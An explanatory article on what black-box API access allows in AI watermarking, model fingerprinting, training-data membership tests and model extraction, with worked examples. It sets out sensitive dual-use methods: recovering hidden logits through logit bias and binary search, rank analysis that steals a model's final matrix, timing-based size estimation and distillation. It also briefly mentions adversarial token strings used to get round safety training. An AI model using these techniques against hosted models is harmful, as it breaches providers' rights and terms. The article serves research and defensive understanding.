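# Black-box access in AI watermarking and copyright testing: what can be shown without a model's parameters or gradients

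## What is black-box access, and what is being marked or tested?

Black-box access to an AI model is the ability to choose its inputs and see its outputs without seeing its parameters or internal computations. Most people have this kind of access to most large language models. A company runs the model on its own machines and offers an API, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. Researchers have devised tests that use only this access to try to establish whether a model wrote a given text, whether one model is a copy of another, or whether a model was trained on a copyrighted book or picture. How much such a test can show depends on what the API returns.

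### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a user sends "The capital of France is" to a hosted model. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in LLaMA, about 100,000 in GPT-4). The tokens then go through a long series of calculations with the model's parameters, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. Out comes a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden state, and a last matrix of parameters converts the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the whole process in one line:

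$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g_\theta(p))$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $\theta$ is the set of parameters, $g_\theta(p)$ is the hidden state and $W$ is the last matrix. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "a" and 2 for "located". Softmax gives them probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities, called log-probabilities, are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. They differ from one another by the same amounts as the logits, so they carry nearly all the same information. The server then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next token. A user who receives "Paris" can't tell from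 that one answer whether its probability was 84% or 99%.

During training, software computes how much the error in the model's prediction would change if each parameter moved slightly. These numbers are the gradient, and the software uses them to move every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker can carry the same calculation back to the input to find which small changes to a picture would most change a classifier's answer. Both calculations need the parameters. An outsider can approximate an image classifier's gradient by changing the input slightly and watching the output, but a language model takes in whole tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

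### How much an API gives away

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define them for AI systems and argue that audits need more than queries. Black-box access lets someone design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's internals, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities from which the server samples. White-box access is full access to the system, including its parameters, activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further. They call access "de facto white-box" if an outsider can run any computation on the model but can't copy its parameters.

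The fourth term, outside-the-box access, covers information about how a system was built and deployed, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It isn't on the same scale as the other terms, because someone can have all of a model's parameters without having a list of the books it was trained on.

Grey-box access takes many forms, as Casper and colleagues note, and the differences matter a good deal for watermark and copyright tests. The narrowest API returns only text. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of whether language models can simulate a fair coin, treats the prompt as the only input a user controls and text as the only output a user sees. Some commercial APIs have this restriction. According to *DECK* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, Anthropic's API gives no token log-probabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.6,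 while the APIs for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash do.

A somewhat wider API returns a log-probability for each token that the model generated. In the example, the user would see "Paris" and −0.17 but nothing about the alternatives. An even wider API also lists the most likely alternatives at each step. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* includes such a list among the optional outputs. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed providers' documentation and found limits of 20 alternatives for OpenAI, Gemini and DeepSeek and 5 for Alibaba's Qwen, though these can vary by model.

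Those caps can determine whether a method works. The watermark detector that Lu and colleagues built reads the top 40 tokens, twice as many as the more generous of these commercial APIs return. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's token rankings before and after further training to work out what the training was for. The comparison becomes difficult if an API returns only five tokens from each model and the two lists share few or none.

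Some APIs also let the user add a number, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token before softmax. A large bias can nearly force or nearly ban the token, depending on its sign. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 for up to 300 tokens at a time. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs in response to that paper, but *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) still lists major hosted APIs that document logit bias.

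A user in one of these settings can sometimes work out values that only another setting reveals directly. Suppose a user can see only the top token's log-probability but can set biases, and wants the log-probability of "located". With the server set to output the highest-scoring token every time, the user finds the bias on "located" at which the output changes from "Paris" to "located". That bias is 3, and the log-probability of "Paris" is −0.17, so the log-probability of "located" is −0.17 − 3 = −3.17. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the search, which halves the remaining range with every query and takes 14 queries to narrow a range of 100 to 0.01.

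Someone who sees only a model's text can still estimate its probabilities, though more slowly, by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried this on the open model OLMo-7B with 3 million snippets of its training text, sampling up to 16 continuations of each. Sixteen samples give only a crude estimate, but that was good enough to test whether one model descends from another's training run, because the test needs only a roughly correct ranking. The method could require as many as 48 million queries.

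A tester with the least access can't query the model at all and must find the evidence in a finished output, like a teacher with a suspicious essay. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this the no-box case in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*. It makes sense only for models that generate something substantial, because a one-word output from an image classifier, such as "cat", has no room for a mark.

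| Access | What the tester can do | What the example prompt yields |
|---|---|---|
| No-box | Read a finished text | "Paris", perhaps without the prompt |
| Black-box (text only) | Choose prompts and repeat them | "Paris"; rough odds after many repeats |
| Grey-box: one log-probability per token | The same | "Paris", −0.17 |
| Grey-box: top few log-probabilities | The same | "Paris" −0.17, "a" −2.17 |
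| Grey-box: control over logits | Also raise or lower chosen tokens | The answer under altered odds |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model itself | All logits, the hidden state, parameters and gradients |
| Outside-the-box | Read records of how the model was made | Nothing directly; training data, code and logs instead |

The table follows *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) in classifying access to log-probabilities, logits and changes to the sampling method as grey-box. Other papers use the terms differently. Lu and colleagues call access to the top log-probabilities "black-box", and did not design their method for text-only APIs. *DECK* calls methods that need log-probabilities "white-box". Calling access to probabilities "black-box" makes some sense for image classifiers, because their APIs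 often return class probabilities as their ordinary output. For language models it is confusing, because a method described as black-box may be useless against an API that returns only text. It is safer to check which outputs a method needs than to rely on its label.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a company's chatbot wrote an essay. The test looks for an output watermark, a statistical signal that the company adds to text as the model generates it.

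The company is worried because a rival's new product answers suspiciously like its own chatbot. It may have added a model watermark in advance by training the chatbot's model to give preset answers to a handful of secret inputs (the trigger set). If so, it can send those inputs to the rival's API and check for the preset answers. If not, it can still look for a fingerprint, a trait that the model already had and that a copy would probably share. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the typical example from image classification, a set of inputs so close to the border between two classes that unrelated models tend to classify them differently, while a copy classifies them as the original does.

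A novelist suspects that the same company, the injured party in the previous example, trained the chatbot on a particular novel. Checking this calls for membership inference, a test of whether a given item was in the training data.

The terms are used inconsistently here as well. Sun and colleagues separate watermarks from fingerprints by whether the owner has to modify the model. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, use "fingerprint" for both and call an inserted mark an "invasive" fingerprint, because many recent papers on language models already use the word that way. They also point out that some methods train a signal into the parameters so that it will show up in the text the model writes. They class these methods as text watermarking because the purpose is to trace text, and classifying by purpose seems better than classifying by where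 the signal is stored. The older distinction between watermarks and fingerprints is still worth keeping, because an owner has to insert a watermark before the model gets out but can look for a fingerprint afterwards.

Xu and colleagues recount two disputes from 2024 that show what model owners fear. In January an anonymous user uploaded a large model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Later that year the team behind a model called Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without credit. Both disputed models were public, but when a copy is behind an API, the owner can examine only its answers.

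### Who is involved

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an ownership dispute as a trial. An accuser claims that a suspect model derives from the accuser's source model and gives evidence to a judge, who runs the trigger set on both models. The judge needs only API access to the suspect model, and the model's holder need not know about the check.

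In practice, a test involves a few more roles. The owner is whoever claims the source model. The host runs the suspect model and controls what its API returns, so it has a great deal of power over the evidence. The verifier sends the queries, and may be the owner, the judge or a third party whom both sides trust with the secret trigger set. Users send ordinary prompts, which the verifier's queries may or may not resemble. A rights holder, like the novelist, has a claim on the training data but usually no special access.

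One person or firm can fill several of these roles, and a host can be in the wrong without having stolen any parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe an application provider who pays for access to a well-known model, passes its answers on to customers and claims to have developed the model in-house. A trigger-set test on that product could be positive even though the only copy of the model is on its owner's machines. They also describe the opposite case, in which a provider advertises the well-known model but secretly runs a cheap one, and the absence of the mark is the evidence.

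### Reading the numbers

Nearly every method in this field produces a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as proof. Suppose an owner's trigger set has ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the owner picked the preset answers at random. A researcher checks the test on four copies of the owner's model and five models that are not copies. The copies give 9, 8, 5 and 3 preset answers, and the other models give 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1.

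If the test flags every model with a score of 5 or more, it catches three of the four copies, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 75%. It also flags one of the five innocent models, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 avoids flagging any innocent models but misses half the copies. No threshold here catches every copy without also flagging an innocent model, and Liu and colleagues stress that a judge has to set the threshold before receiving any claim.

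The AUC summarises a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores above a randomly chosen innocent model. In the example, the copy scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1.

The AUC can make a test look better than it is. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examined a simple attack that guesses a picture was in the training set if the model's error on it is low. The attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of training and other pictures. But when they set it to flag only 0.1% of the pictures from outside the training set, it caught none of the training pictures. The AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that no court or company would use because they flag more than half of the cases that shouldn't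 be flagged. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low, fixed FPR, and many papers now give the TPR at 1% FPR.

Five innocent models are too few to measure an FPR of 1%. A researcher can test hundreds more or calculate how innocent models should behave. An innocent model should hit a randomly chosen preset answer one time in four, so its probability of getting 8 or more hits in ten questions is about 0.0004. This is a p-value, the probability, under a stated assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The same calculation gives an FPR of about 2% for a threshold of 6 and about 0.35% for a threshold of 7, so 7 is the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR below 1%. At that threshold, the test catches two of the four copies.

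The calculation assumes that an innocent model has a one-in-four chance of matching each of the owner's preset answers. If most models favour those answers, innocent models will match more often and the p-value will be far too small. The calculation also assumes that the accuser didn't test many models and report only the highest score. Someone who ran the test on 2,400 innocent models should expect one of them to score 8 or more, and could take only that result to court. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that selective reporting of this kind makes p-values essentially impossible to interpret.

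They also warn against reading a p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.0004 doesn't mean a 0.04% chance that the suspect is innocent, because that chance also depends on how common guilt was to begin with. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) raises the same problem for tests of training data, where the training set is often a small part of everything someone might test. Suppose a rights holder checks 10,000 texts, 10 of which were in the training data, using a test with a TPR of 50% at 1% FPR. The test will flag about 5 of the 10, along with about 100 texts that the model never saw.

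## Why do so many schemes assume that only the API is available?

Anyone who runs a model on private machines can refuse to show its parameters, and someone hosting a stolen model has a good reason to. An owner who suspects theft usually has to start with the API, which any customer can use. Researchers didn't plan for API-only access when they invented the first model watermarks, because they had openly shared models in mind.

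### From reading the weights to asking questions

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a string of bits in the parameters, or weights, of an image classifier. The owner generates a secret grid of random numbers with one row per bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies each number in its row by a matching value from the weights and adds up the products. A total of zero or more means 1, and a negative total means 0. During training, an extra penalty pushes the weights towards values that give the chosen bits. A 256-bit mark hardly changed the classifier's error rate (7.97%, against 8.04% without it). In their tests, a mark was still complete after they had deleted 65% of the parameters, but nobody can read the mark this way without access to the weights.

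Later that year, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) objected in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* that this works only on a network the owner can inspect locally. They wanted a mark that an owner could check by sending pictures to an online service. They made pictures very close to the border between two classes. The model got half of these pictures wrong, and they trained it a little further until it got them all right. The pictures and their correct labels became the key. They assumed that an unmarked model would have a 50% chance of giving the expected answer to each picture. On that assumption, it would make fewer than 42 errors in 100 less than 5% of the time, so they counted fewer than 42 errors as a match.

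The even odds are doubtful. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential Weighting* (2019) points out that this extra training is the same as adversarial training, which developers use to protect classifiers against pictures of this kind. A model that an innocent developer had protected this way might be mistaken for a stolen copy.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, also objected that an owner could use the key to a mark in the weights only once, because anyone who learned the key could remove the mark. Their own scheme used a trigger set with deliberately wrong preset answers. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, judged that access to a suspect model's parameters was often unrealistic and that access through a query interface was a more realistic assumption.

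Recent papers also argue that a verifier shouldn't have the weights even if the host could be made to show them. Xiong, Wu and colleagues warn in *iSeal* that if an accusation were enough to inspect someone else's model, people would make false accusations to steal models. *VeriDIP* (2023) argues that giving parameters or training data to an outside agency puts their owners at risk. These are good reasons not to give the weights to an accuser, but weaker reasons to stop a neutral expert from inspecting them on the host's own machines.

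### Who can see what

The same assumption turns up in at least four kinds of dispute, and the two sides have different access in each.

| Dispute | What the suspected party has | What the other party has |
|---|---|---|
| A host serves stolen or leaked weights | The whole model and control over its answers | Its own original model; only answers from the suspect |
| A customer copies a model by querying it | The original's answers; all of the copy | The original and any records of queries; at most answers from the copy |
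| A reader thinks that AI wrote a text | The text, its history and the chance to edit it | The finished text |
| A rights holder thinks that a developer trained on a protected work | The model, the training data and the records | The work itself; the model's answers |

In a dispute over stolen weights, the host has far more access to the model than the owner, who sees only what the API returns. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, assume that the host can run and alter the weights offline and knows how the fingerprinting method works. The host lacks only the owner's secret random choices and a second model of the same quality, since a host that had one would have little reason to steal another.

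Still, the owner has the original model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lets the owner use the original's probabilities and gradients to design the questions, but only text when putting them to the suspect model. Le Merrer and colleagues also used gradients to make their border pictures. So a method that needs no gradients from the suspect may still depend heavily on the original's gradients, which a model's owner can supply but a novelist with a complaint about training data can't.

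When a customer copies a model through its API, it is the thief who has black-box access. The customer collects many answers and trains a new model on them. A thief who takes the weights will probably take the mark too, Boenisch notes, but a model trained on answers may inherit only part of it. There is no obvious way for a mark like Uchida and colleagues' to transfer, since the new model has its own weights. A trigger set is more likely to transfer, but the customer may never have sent any input that resembled a trigger.

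Someone reading a suspicious text has only no-box access and may not know which model to suspect. A model's owner can be in nearly the same position. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023), which is about image generators, covers the case where the verifier has only pictures from the suspect model, perhaps gathered from social networks.

The developer's records would help the rights holder more than the weights would, because the records might answer the question directly. "Black-box" is a slightly misleading description of this dispute, since the best evidence is outside the model.

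In a paper's title, "black-box" may describe the verifier, the attacker or both. *VeriDIP* has a black-box verifier and two kinds of attacker: outsiders who copy a model by querying it, and insiders who have the weights and try to disguise the model by training it further or deleting some of them. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) limits the verifier to labels or the top few probabilities but lets the attacker have either query access or the weights. *iSeal* gives the attacker all the weights and the verifier only the API. A method that often succeeds against insiders may still fail against outsiders who train a new model from scratch, so comparing two "black-box" methods requires knowing which party each one denies access to the weights.

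### What settled two real cases

Nasery and colleagues motivate their work with the Mistral leak and the Llama3-V affair. Both are real examples of the problem, but neither shows an API test settling a dispute.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that people noticed that the leaked model, miqu-1-70b, used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored surprisingly well on benchmarks. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized" (a quantised model stores its parameters less precisely to save memory). They couldn't tell whether Mistral had leaked it on purpose or an employee or customer had done so without permission. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter publicly by confirming that it was a quantised version of an old Mistral model, retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He also called the leaked copy "watermarked",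 but in the statement VentureBeat quotes, he didn't say what sort of mark it was or whether anyone had used it to identify the model.

The evidence about Llama3-V was much more detailed. A user set out the accusation in a public discussion on Hugging Face, and the MiniCPM team replied there with its own findings. The two projects had the same model structure, configuration and tokenizer, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had added. Llama3-V's published files ran on MiniCPM's code once the parameters were renamed.

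The team also had a test that needed only questions and answers. It had trained its MiniCPM model to read a rare ancient Chinese script, found on bamboo strips from the Warring States period, using scans that it hadn't released. On 1,000 pictures of these characters, Llama3-V and the MiniCPM model gave exactly the same answer 87% of the time. Other pairs of models based on Llama 3 never agreed. Llama3-V misread 236 pictures and the MiniCPM model misread 194, including 182 that both misread. If the errors had been independent, both models would have misread only about 46 of the same pictures. An overlap of 182 is large, even though two models that can read the script would probably struggle with many of the same characters.

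Nasery and colleagues credit the withdrawal of Llama3-V to public scrutiny using black-box fingerprinting. That description fits the bamboo test, which would have worked through an API. But the accusers also had the files, and comparing the code and configuration ruled out many innocent explanations that matching answers would have left open. Two of the students involved also apologised and conceded that "our architecture is very similar", according to SCMP's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. On its own, that statement admits to less than copying the parameters.

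### When the verifier has more than an API

For open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the assumption is often too strict. If someone adapts such a model and publishes the new weights without credit, the original developer can download them and compare them with its own. If a company offers the adapted model only through an API, the developer can only query it, even though the company has every parameter of the original. A court can also order a developer to disclose records or let an expert examine a model.

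Open weights also help customers check whether a host is running the model it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only text from the API, but it scores that text by running its own copy of the advertised model and measuring how unlikely each answer is under that model, so it wouldn't work for a closed model.

### When the API gives less than the theory expects

Many schemes treat the suspect as a model that takes a prompt and returns its own answer. But the host of a commercial API, even an honest one, may change both the prompt and how the answer is generated. Hosts add system prompts, which are instructions the model reads before the user's prompt, and choose the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. They may also penalise repeated words. *API-TAIL* classified 36 APIs for two open models. Ten ran heavily quantised weights, documented adding their own system prompt, or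 ignored the user's requested temperature. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) warns that changes like these, as well as further training or merging with another model, can disrupt a fingerprint that relies on exact answers.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how system prompts affect two tests that compare an API's text with text from a trusted copy of the model. When the only change to a model was an added system prompt, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time, and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did so 53% of the time. Model Equality Testing had earlier flagged 11 of 31 commercial APIs for Llama models. With error rates this high, a flag might mean a different model or just a system prompt. An owner who used such a test to look for a stolen copy could miss one because a system prompt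 had been added to it.

Wang and colleagues' own test is based on which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar event. Its false alarm rate was 7% when system prompts were added. It can also be used with APIs that return only the tool call when a model uses a tool, which leaves text-based tests nothing to analyse.

Allowing for honest variation can make tests less sensitive. *API-TAIL* recalibrated the same two text-based tests to tolerate a realistic range of settings. With 200 requests, neither then caught a host that secretly sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL*'s own test caught this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings, but its success varied with the host. Under ordinary user settings, it caught one substitute 69% of the time when a third-party provider served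 it, and never when the developer's own platform did. The substitute was the same model in both cases, so the difference presumably came from how the two hosts ran it.

Routing between models can also make a trigger-set test miss a stolen copy. Take the ten-question test from the previous section, where a score of 7 or more counts as proof, and suppose the copy gives every preset answer, so it scores 10 when it handles all the questions. If the host sends a random half of all requests to an unrelated model that matches one preset answer in four by chance, the service will reach 7 only about 45% of the time. This can happen even if the host doesn't know about the test. A host that does know could lower the score further by recognising the verifier's queries and choosing which model answers them.

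Filters can have the same effect by accident. *AdaptPrint* (2026) notes that services may block queries and answers that look malicious. Some fingerprint queries are strings of random-looking tokens, which their designers find with the same search technique that attackers use to get round a model's safety training. Nasery and colleagues point out that other researchers have proposed filtering out such strings to stop those attacks. An honest host that used this defence would also block the fingerprint test.

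*AdaptPrint* also assumes that the model behind the service stays the same during a test, on the grounds that updates take longer than a short exchange of queries. That seems reasonable for a few dozen queries, but much less safe for the test of model descent in the previous section, which could need 48 million. At ten queries a second, that test would take nearly eight weeks, and the host might well update the model in that time.

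## What can be learned or copied through an API alone?

A company that offers an API wants to sell a model's answers without giving away the model, but the answers of a simple model can be enough to reconstruct it completely. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied services that let customers train small models and charge others to query them. The paper is the usual starting point for research on model extraction, which means reconstructing a model, or facts about it, from its answers.

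Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and turns the total into a probability. The services returned the probability along with the yes-or-no answer, and taking the logarithm of the odds converts it back into the total. Suppose a model uses two inputs to predict whether a customer will repay a loan. With both inputs at 0 it returns 26.9%, a total of −1, so the constant is −1. With only the first input at 1 it returns 73.1%, a total of 1, so the first weight is 2. With only the second at 1 it returns 37.8%, a total of −0.5, so the second weight is 0.5, and three queries have recovered the whole model.

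Tramèr and colleagues copied two models of this type on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries. On another service, BigML, they copied decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using the confidence values to identify which branch each input had reached. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. They had trained the target models themselves. Even when a model returned only the yes-or-no answer, which is the obvious defence, they could make copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but this took up to 100 times as many queries.

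Someone copying a model may want fidelity, which means that the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input, even when the original is wrong. Or they may only want the copy to be about as good at the same tasks. Researchers have reconstructed only a small part of large language models, but AI companies report that rivals are copying their models' abilities on a huge scale.

### Why answers reveal a model's structure

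Earlier methods for reconstructing neural networks start at the input and work upwards, but they don't scale to large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues started at the other end, with the last matrix. As the first section explained, this matrix, $W$, converts the hidden state $h$ into the logits $z$:

$$z = Wh$$

The hidden state is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$, the hidden dimension, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size. One version of LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

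For example, a tiny model might have a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. If its hidden state is (x, y), the logits are x for token A, y for B, x + y for C, 2x − y for D and x − y for E. Three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 5).

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5 |
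| E | 2 | −1 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only these logits can notice that the third column equals the first plus twice the second. The logits for tokens A and B are enough to work out this rule, and the outsider could then use it to predict the other three logits in the third column. Any further prompt will also produce a column that is a weighted sum of the first two, because any pair of hidden numbers is a weighted sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2).

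The rank of a table is the number of columns left after dropping each one that is a mix of those before it. Here the rank is 2 no matter how many prompts the outsider adds. In general, the rank of a table of logits can't exceed the hidden dimension, and it equals the hidden dimension if the prompts are varied enough and $W$ has no redundant columns.

Converting logits to log-probabilities raises the rank from 2 to 3. The conversion subtracts the same amount from every number in a column, but the amount differs between prompts. In the example, the amounts are 5.45, 3.45 and 10.02. Token A's log-probabilities are therefore −2.45, −2.45 and −5.02, whereas the old recipe would make the third about −7.4. The rank can't exceed 3 because every column is now a mix of the two original columns and a column of ones. An outsider can bring it back to 2 by subtracting each column's average from the numbers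 in it.

Real outputs also contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mix of the others. Carlini and colleagues measured how much the outputs varied in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation dropped to almost nothing. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. Their estimate was within one of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

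The same calculation recovers $W$, but not exactly, because different versions of $W$ can produce the same logits. For example, doubling every hidden number and halving every entry of $W$ leaves the logits unchanged, as does any other reversible mixing of the hidden numbers that $W$ then undoes. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow the possibilities. Many models rescale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, and taking this into account leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined. The same paper describes how to detect a narrower layer one layer deeper. If information has passed through such a layer, the hidden states vary in fewer ways than the rank suggests, and the difference can reveal it.

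### What researchers got from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. They and another group, working at the same time, recovered the missing values by using logit bias to push unlikely tokens into the short list of log-probabilities that the API returns.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) calculated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that an outsider needs about 25,000 calls to get a full set of probabilities for one prompt, given a vocabulary of 100,000 and an API that lists five tokens. They also found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different probabilities for the same request. If a server switches at random between four versions, the number rises to about 133,000. But once an outsider has as many full sets as the model has hidden dimensions, a new prompt needs only about 800 calls, for the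 same reason that tokens A and B were enough in the example.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final weight matrix of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The hidden dimension was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the hidden dimension, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the matrix would cost under $2,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension was about 4,096.

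Recovering the last matrix reveals only a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA model, that matrix holds about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. Still, companies keep the hidden dimension secret because it gives an idea of the model's total size, and before 2024 nobody had extracted any exact parameters from a commercial language model this way.

Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might want to leave this access open. The set of outputs a model can produce depends on its last matrix, so that set can serve as a signature. A customer could use it to check which model an API is serving or to notice an unannounced update. Closing the leak would make these checks harder, because a verifier needs the same information from the API as a thief does.

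OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs instead. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model generated and no longer allow logit bias. That seems too broad, because Lu and colleagues found lists of up to 20 alternative tokens in providers' documentation. But without logit bias, a list of 20 contains only tokens that are already likely, and the lists for different prompts may barely overlap.

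### What one log-probability still reveals

Ellis and colleagues' own method, NightVision, needs only one log-probability per generated token. It uses strange prompts that make the next token very uncertain, so repeated sampling produces a wide range of tokens. Each sample fills in one cell of a table like the one above. After enough samples, the table is complete for some set of tokens across many prompts, and the rank of this completed part estimates the hidden dimension. The method needs many samples because the set must contain more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions.

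A second step uses the time the API takes to respond. For long inputs, Ellis and colleagues model the response time as

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the model (its depth), $\ell$ is the length of the input, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit using open models. With an estimate of $d$ from the first step, they can solve for $L$. They then estimate the total number of parameters by assuming that the model has roughly the same design as LLaMA.

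NightVision, which estimates a model's hidden dimension, depth and total size, was tested on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and 12 were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, but it was given the true hidden dimension for that test. When it had to use its own estimate of the hidden dimension in a test on larger models, the average error in total size was about 65%, which could make an 8-billion-parameter model look like one with 3 billion or 13 billion.

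The errors could be larger on a commercial service. The researchers ran the models themselves and say they haven't tested the timing step in varied serving environments. A commercial host may queue requests, process them in batches or use unfamiliar hardware. Even in the researchers' own tests, the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of $\beta$ from the other models.

NightVision is also very expensive. For models with billions of parameters, it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. The largest budget in the study, about 800 billion tokens, would cost about $800,000. NightVision took 12 to 190 times as many tokens to get the hidden dimension roughly right as Carlini and colleagues' method would need with logit bias. The largest budget covers a million samples of each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion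 requests. At 1,000 requests a second, that would take more than seven months, which gives a provider plenty of time to notice.

A provider can block the first step by returning no log-probabilities, as Anthropic reportedly does for at least one Claude model. But the model's text output can still reveal some information. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li (2026) that uses only text to estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it has stored, since storing more facts takes more parameters.

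### Copying what a model can do

For a company that wants a competing product, a rival model's answers are more useful than its dimensions, because the company can train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when the answers come from a competitor that forbids it. The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that US companies have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights from theft, and that distillation gets round this protection because it doesn't require the weights.

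In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), it accused seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers.

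| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | — | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | — | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
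| MiniMax | Over 13 million | — |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

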